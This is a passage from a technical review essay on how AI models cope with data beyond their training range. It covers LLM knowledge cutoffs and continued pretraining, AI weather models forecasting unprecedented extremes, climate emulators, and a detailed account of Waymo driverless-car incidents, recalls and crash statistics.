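A model can also score lower on questions written after its training cutoff even if changes in the world have not hurt its performance. If the older test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized them, which would raise its score on those questions but not on newer ones.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two causes by writing different kinds of question from the same material. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from recent mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models with various cutoffs scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoff. But when models had to fill in missing words in papers' abstracts, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and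 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones.

Memory of the abstracts probably explains most of that fall. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of the model OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in questions but only 18% of the multi-step problems. They also tested LiveCodeBench, a programming test known for a drop in scores after the cutoff. The clear drop disappeared when they had o4-mini rewrite the problems so that the same solutions still worked.

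These results are good news for pretraining, because the models' reasoning carried over to new papers without measurable loss. (The small gain may only mean that the newer papers were easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.) But a theorem published after the cutoff requires little knowledge of recent events. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 points worse after its cutoff, and still 5.0 points worse when o4-mini reworded the questions. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from missing knowledge of the events. The effects for two older models were smaller and less consistent.

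*LLMLagBench* (2025) uses this ignorance to find when a model's training data really end. It tests models on 1,713 hand-checked questions about events that were hard to predict, and identifies dates at which their accuracy changes sharply. This is useful because a model's knowledge often stops earlier than its stated cutoff, as Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024.

### Updating a model instead of retraining it

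A goal in the 2021 problem statement was to build models that adapt to a changing world. The simplest way to update a model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new data, but this is expensive. Continued pretraining instead trains the existing model further on new data. Its main risk is forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing some of the old data into the new, which is called replay.

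*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CLIP models, after first measuring the need for it. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate than newer open models at matching images with captions from 2021 and 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On ImageNet's categories, the gap was only about 1% overall, but about 4% for motor vehicles. The problem did not show up on the shifted versions of ImageNet, where OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones.

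Garg and colleagues sorted a large web collection by date and trained models in seven yearly steps, from 2016 to 2022. The table shows what percentage of the time the models ranked the right match first, averaged over test years before, during and after the latest training year.

| Yearly training | Earlier years | Current year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
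| Continue on new data and all old data | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Retrain from scratch on all data | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Continuing training with all the old data came close to full retraining and used about a quarter of the compute. Replaying only as much old data as there was new data worked nearly as well, scoring 60.9% on earlier years. The choice of method made almost no difference on later years, and even full retraining could not prepare a model for images newer than its training data.

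Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month. They then continued training it month by month, on about 3 billion tokens from each later crawl, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff.

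The next table shows how much higher each method's perplexity was than that of the last retrained model, which was trained on text from every month. The figures are converted from the logarithms reported in the paper.

| Replay | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| Half of each month's training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Equal shares from all months so far | 0.1% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
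| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

Without replay, the model forgot much of the older web. Giving every month an equal share of the training prevented this but left too little room for new text, because after 100 months only 1% of the training text came from the current month. Using half old and half new text was a good compromise. When Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over the years, the model matched the retrained models on older months, and the process took 2.6 times less compute than training all seven of them.

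The comparison slightly favors continued training, because by any given month the continued model had trained on more text than the retrained one. When both had trained on the same amount, the retrained model still did better on both earlier and current months. It also kept a small lead on standard tests of general ability.

A larger model did not generalize better to future data. Li and colleagues also compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as in the table. Without replay, perplexity on later months was higher than that of a retrained model of the same size, by 16.6% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger one. The larger model did forget slightly less.

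*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. It tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated automatically from each day's news, which *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduced. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points for events after the cutoff and 0.5 points for earlier events, as one would expect if the models had learned new facts. But true-or-false accuracy rose by 4.6 points for later events and 5.4 for earlier ones, and the models also improved on news from after the new training data ended. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than new facts, perhaps better handling of the question format.

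Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one point of the original models'. Forgetting still occurred, with about six right answers lost for every ten gained. Öncel and colleagues did not deliberately add old data, but 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had appeared in earlier ones, so training on the new crawls also replayed older data.

Size did not predict which models learned most. Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, gained more than Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that on another test, FreshBench, newer models were more capable but often declined faster on material from after their release. Scale has made models better at a given date, but the evidence that it slows their decline is weak. Training on newer text brought their knowledge up to date.

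### What search can and cannot repair

Most assistants can now look things up, so they don't need retraining for each new fact. In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Lazaridou and colleagues had already shown that an outdated model can make good use of such a document. With nothing to read, models whose training text ended years before 2019 were much less accurate when asked who held various government offices that year. But when given a news article containing the answer, models trained up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 did equally well on questions about 2009 news.

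Copying from earlier in the article explains much of this. The outdated model's perplexity on a recently coined or newly common word was 695 the first time the word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could process at once.

Öncel and colleagues note that accuracy on Daily Oracle kept falling over time even with retrieval. Because Daily Oracle is meant to test forecasting, a search for earlier articles may not turn up the answer, so this result is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems.

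The problem is harder to fix when the training data repeat an old answer many times. *Asking For An Old Friend* describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. Accuracy fell sharply on these questions, and the models often gave the outdated answer, which was more common in their training text. A search could find the newer evidence, but the system would have to detect that it needed to search and then give more weight to one recent paper than to many older ones.

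Programming libraries also change, as developers rename functions, change their inputs, and mark old ones as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which 25% to 38% of the relevant calls that models wrote for eight Python libraries were deprecated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarizes that work and gives the age of the training data as the main cause.

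Giving the model documentation helps somewhat. *RustEvo^2* (2025) cites promising results from retrieving descriptions of what has changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* mentions gains of up to 13.5% on unfamiliar Rust functions, but also warns that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training. Naming the library version is even less reliable. It made no measurable difference for any model family in *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests models on several versions of popular Python libraries. Training data mix code for many versions, often without labels, so a model may have had little chance to learn what a version number implies. Running the code will expose a function that no longer exists, but it can miss a deprecated one, which usually still works.

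Training on newer text can change these habits, but how much old text to mix back in, known as replay, depends on the library. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on the documentation of PyTorch, a library from 2016 that changes quickly, and NumPy, a much older one. Compared with no replay, training on half old text raised perplexity on then-current PyTorch documentation by about 3% and lowered it on NumPy's by about 3%. A developer who updates one model for both libraries has to accept higher perplexity on one of them or vary the amount of replay by subject.

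## Weather and climate models tested on extremes left out of their training

Researchers can establish what is missing from a weather model's training data more easily than from a language model's, because most weather models learn from one well-measured record, ERA5. This reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines observations with a physical model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. A storm's strength in ERA5 is a number, so researchers can delete every storm above a threshold, retrain a model and test it on storms stronger than any in its training data. Removing the sketches from a web collection, by contrast, took a trained classifier and thousands of hand labels.

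These experiments are only indirect evidence about web-scale pretraining, because the models learn from about four decades of atmospheric data rather than from text or captioned images. They show how well training on broad historical data prepares a model for events outside the range of that data. The same physical laws also govern weak and strong storms, which should make extrapolation easier than it is for next year's political events.

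### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Unlike a black swan, it is something experts can foresee. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such events artificially by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia, on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

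One version of the training data left out every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so a control version left out the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

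The networks trained without strong storms could not forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data or the control version had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Someone relying on these forecasts would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that they were wrong. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the threshold, these networks predicted that it would weaken toward the intensities in their training data.

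All the networks were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of cyclones, so the problem did not show up in ordinary scores. In the terms used for image models, the networks had similar in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy.

The training data still included low pressure, because Sun and colleagues had kept storms from outside the tropics, which often reach it. But wind and pressure are related differently in those storms than in tropical cyclones, because those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapor.

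Training on strong storms in one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. In two further versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. These networks forecast that Category 5 storms in the affected basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset.

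Another possible remedy is to build physical laws into a network. Away from the surface, the forces in a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the center, *V* the wind speed around it, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, forecasts violated this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The missing examples therefore explain the failure better than the missing physics.

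The experiment covers only one early model. The test storms were at least 18 hPa deeper than anything tropical in the reduced training data, so the results do not show whether a network could extrapolate slightly beyond its training range.

### Borrowing from similar events elsewhere

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined a storm that brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai in April 2024. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm.

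The paper distinguishes extrapolation (learning from weaker events in the same place) from "translocation" (learning from equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere). Dubai's rain was a regional gray swan, because similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere.

To find out which mechanism was at work, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. This supports translocation, but less clearly than the hurricane experiment does. The altered data still contained the strong storms but with false rainfall totals, so the model may have learned from fine-tuning that such storms never bring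 more than 30 mm.

Translocation resembles what CLIP seems to do when it recognizes a sketched animal after training on photographs of that animal and sketches of other animals. Broad training data can make up for local gaps if it includes the same kind of event elsewhere. These two studies give little reason to expect accurate forecasts of events that are unprecedented everywhere. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five storms that brought over 90 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Part of this error comes from the model's tendency to smooth out small-scale detail, which training on more examples of extremes might not fix.

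A newer result is more encouraging. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a rainfall generator called StormGen on storms in southeast Texas, withholding the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the early rainfall from each withheld storm. For a typical one, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak intensity.

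StormGen produced storms beyond its training range, but its task was easier than forecasting. The researchers instructed it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster must predict whether a storm will become extreme. Such a model could help engineers test flood defenses even if it couldn't warn anyone of a particular flood. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that a climate emulator run for 10,560 simulated years produced extremes outside its training data, but leaves open whether their statistics are reliable.

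### Record heat, cold and wind

Real record-breaking events allow a larger test without retraining. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place broke its own 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

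In a comparison with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly did better on ordinary weather, but HRES did better on all three kinds of record-breaking event at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near each place's historical extreme. They also forecast too few records.

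Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is unfair. The AI models were trained to minimize squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Suppose the record is 38°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C. The best forecast by squared error is 37°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%.

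This explains why such models forecast too few records, but not why they underestimate them more than HRES does. If the temperature reaches 40°C in the example, the average forecast is 3 degrees too low. A single random simulation is also 3 degrees too low on average, because it is right half the time and 6 degrees too low the other half. HRES must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid.

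The better test is to compare forecasts that give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022. They compared two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based simulations, both with and without a standard statistical correction to the ensemble. The ranges in the table cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Records above every simulation (%) | Typical error on records (K) | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead (%) |
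|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45 | 2.8–4.1 | – |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 9–16 | 1.4–2.9 | 14 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21 | 1.4–2.9 | 21 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17 | 1.4–2.9 | 24 |

The typical error is the root mean square error of each ensemble's average. The three lower rows share one reported range. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so it also penalizes false alarms.

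A simple correction removed most of the physics ensemble's disadvantage in missed records and error size, so much of that disadvantage came from known biases. The AI models kept a clear lead on the Brier score, but that lead depends partly on the reference data. The physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead when the reference was ERA5 instead of ECMWF's operational analysis. The AI models led again, by 7% and 10%, when the reference was data from 5,778 weather stations.

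These results refute the general claim that AI models forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones. But, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that AI models can extrapolate. Both studies define a record by place and month, and a temperature that is unprecedented in London in July is common in many other places. Most of these records are therefore probably regional gray swans, and translocation could be enough to forecast them.

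The advantage also does not extend to every kind of model or extreme. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that six deterministic AI models generally correctly predicted fewer episodes of extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted tropical cyclone positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. Position is easier to predict because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

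A newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of track, intensity and size for 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. Better data on strong storms evidently helps with intensity, but this model's training data included such storms, so its accuracy is not evidence against the gray swan result.

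### Climates with no precedent

Climate emulators face a larger shift because they must predict the effects of greenhouse gas levels absent from the historical record. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, tested ClimaX, a foundation model pretrained on climate simulations, and two simpler networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM. They trained all three to predict temperature and precipitation from emissions, using only simulated data for 1850 to 2014. The table shows the percentage change in error relative to the error on held-out data from the same period, for one of the two climate simulations they used.

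| Test | Variable | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.9 | −3.6 | +4.8 |
| 2015–2023 | Precipitation | +2.3 | +1.9 | +5.2 |
| Low emissions to 2100 | Temperature | −3.6 | −4.2 | +4.6 |
| Low emissions to 2100 | Precipitation | +4.2 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| High emissions to 2100 | Temperature | −3.9 | −4.6 | +8.2 |
| High emissions to 2100 | Precipitation | +7.2 | +6.7 | +8.4 |

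ClimaX was the most accurate model throughout, but its accuracy fell the most under every shift. Its pretraining had included historical simulations from the same collection, which should have helped it.

All three models were poor to begin with, so the small percentages are not reassuring. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, while the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. Models this poor have little accuracy to lose, which may also be why two of them did slightly better on a much hotter climate than on the past. Agana Navarro and colleagues attribute that improvement to the simple relation between carbon dioxide and temperature. Either way, the study is weak evidence about how a well-trained foundation model would extrapolate.

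An ocean emulator did better on the climate of 6,000 years ago, a milder test because it did not require values far outside the training data. The emulator reproduced large-scale patterns but had trouble with the ocean interior, according to *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026). Further training that improved its standard scores did not always improve its results on the ancient climate.

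### Satellite models that can decline to answer

If a model cannot handle every rare condition, a warning when it is likely to fail would help. In *SHRUG-FM*, Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025) built a warning system for a small foundation model pretrained on satellite images from 250,000 locations. The model mapped burn scars, floods and landslides. They counted a map as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or 0.5 for landslides.

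SHRUG-FM combines three kinds of warning sign:

- The place is unusual compared with the pretraining data, for example in elevation, land cover or distance from the pretraining locations.
- The model's internal representation of the image is far from those of the pretraining images.
- Several versions of the model, trained separately for the task, disagree.

A small decision tree uses these signs to choose which maps to accept and which to send to a person. The table shows the percentage of maps that failed, both overall and among the half that each method ranked safest.

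| Task | All maps | Safest half, SHRUG-FM | Safest half, disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33 | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| Floods | 21 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Landslides | 53 | 42.5 | 41.2 |

The system helped substantially with burn scars, but for floods and landslides it did no better at this level than disagreement alone. Even in the safest half, more than 40% of the landslide maps failed. The landslide test had only 68 images, so its figures are rough.

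In an earlier summary of the burn scar work, Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues (2025) reported that failures were concentrated in low-lying areas and large river basins. They suggested that the pretraining data contained too few images of such places, but did not test this by adding more. In the full paper, failures were sometimes easier to predict without the geographic signs, so rarity in the pretraining data is at best a partial guide to where the model will fail.

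## Driverless cars: rare events in a deployed system

Waymo's driverless taxis can refer a confusing scene to a remote worker for help, much as SHRUG-FM sends doubtful satellite maps to a person. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars are the longest public test so far of how a partly learned system handles rare events. The main example in the 2021 problem statement, the stop sign, also came from driving.

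### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. The table compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
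| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rates come from police records in the same areas and give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human rate in the last row, because about a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. The first row is based on few crashes, since Waymo's figures imply it had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

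The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at about half (88 compared with 169).

Other studies also found that the cars crash less. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it counted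 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, a rate 68% lower than the human one.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, because its cars have not driven enough there yet, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. It also counts only crashes, so it omits cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus or blocks an intersection without a collision. Many of the documented failures in unusual situations are of this kind.

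### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Others stopped inside intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them (Associated Press, *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Waymo suspended its service that evening.

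A single dark traffic light is routine, and Waymo's software treats it as a four-way stop. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage, but it does not say how often a car got stuck, so the figure is not a success rate. Cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they can go, and so many did so at once that the answers came late. Axios reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have made the delays worse, although Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog.

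Some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the problem by sending the cars information about regional outages, so that they would pause less at dark signals, and by revising its emergency plans.

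### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for buses and then drove on too early. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older software feature kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release from August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, so the car moved on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped, and in December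 it filed a formal recall.

Driverless cars continued to pass school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

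In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but there may also have been violations that nobody caught.

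### Closed freeways, floodwater and a hidden police officer

The freeway failures of 2026 were the most telling because they recurred after several attempts to fix them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first ones. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones because the software did not recognize the closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

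Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25. Between October 1 and November 6, however, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo released another update on November 6, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports. (The recall papers date this to November 9, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives November 5. If the earlier date is right, these entries came before the update.)

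In another incident that month, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was still to stay off freeways.

Waymo took a similar approach to floods. On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo then restricted when and where its cars could drive if flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix.

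A second recall in November concerned traffic officers' directions that override the usual rules, a situation close to the 2021 stop-sign examples. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software for this case on November 6.

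### Which part of the system failed

These failures are evidence about pretraining only if the learned parts of the system caused them. A driverless car also depends on detailed maps, remote workers, priorities set by engineers and limits on where it may drive. In the flood, the software detected the water but responded incorrectly. In the first school-bus cases, it had recognized the bus well enough to yield. During the outage, cars waited for a cautious confirmation step designed for a smaller fleet. More varied training images would probably not have prevented any of these failures. They might have helped in Phoenix, where the software missed the closures, and in the earlier collisions with chains and gates, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes to how the software detected or responded to these barriers.

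However, the shortage of remote help is partly related to weak perception, because a car requests help when its software is uncertain. Most drivers could tell whether a school bus in front of them had its red lights flashing, and a more reliable model could have done so without help. The August 2025 release also made errors in predicting what other vehicles would do. Developers usually use a trained network for this task, but the recall report does not describe how the new method worked.

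Some incidents may not be software failures. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries, and the regulator opened an investigation. An attentive human driver might also have hit the child, or might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

The good results are just as hard to attribute. Waymo's software eliminates speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. A car can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle a row of traffic cones worse than most of them would.

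### Web-pretrained models for rare scenes

Models pretrained on the web may recognize things that seldom appear in driving records. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's use of such a model. One network handles fast reactions using data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's multimodal model Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the next lane is clear, a system that only avoids obstacles might drive past, but a model that has learned about fires from the web can favor another route. The recall reports do not mention this second network, so they are not evidence for or against it.

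A research model from Waymo, *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), relied on Gemini more heavily. It took camera images and written directions and produced the car's planned path as text. It could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a long-tail test for such models. Its 4,021 recorded driving segments show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as unusual construction zones and debris on the road. A model has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored several possible paths for each scene on a scale up to 10, and the model's score depends on how closely its plan matches the paths they preferred.

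*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won the benchmark's 2025 competition with an average score of 7.99. It is a general image-and-text model with 3 billion parameters, trained further on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's long-tail driving. On the validation scenes, the version before the final training stage scored 8.12, almost the same score as the recorded expert driving.

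So a small pretrained model can learn to plan well in rare scenes from little driving data. But its further training included long-tail scenes from the same source as the test, so the result does not show that web pretraining alone would have been enough. In the test, the model also never has to respond to the results of its own plan, as it would on a road. And an average score of 7.99 could include a few plans that would have caused a crash.

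### Why average scores cannot certify rare events

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a failure, independent of all other miles. The probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a failure. If there is one failure, it takes about 474 million.

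US drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a claim about fatal crashes needs data from roughly that many miles or more. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to assess deaths separately. Its evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because these are more common than deaths among human drivers. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, which gives an upper bound on its rate of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate of 21.

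These calculations hold only if conditions do not change, and the software changes often. The release that caused the first school-bus failures reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it about seven weeks later, on November 5. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported in an update on its first 170 million miles, the fleet would drive 28 million miles in that time. Driving that far without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles. Waymo gets its much larger total by adding up miles from all its releases. This assumes that the old miles are a fair guide to the new software, but the August release introduced a failure that earlier ones did not have.

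Failures are also not independent, because all the cars run similar software and can encounter the same unusual scene. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on a single day in May.

A benchmark of rare scenes gives more information per test than ordinary driving, but the same limit applies. A model that planned safely in all 4,021 segments of *WOD-E2E* could still fail in as many as one in 1,340 such scenes. A test can also miss failures that appear only at a larger scale. Waymo says its confirmation step had worked in smaller power outages. More tests of that size would not have revealed the backlog that formed when much of the city lost power at once.
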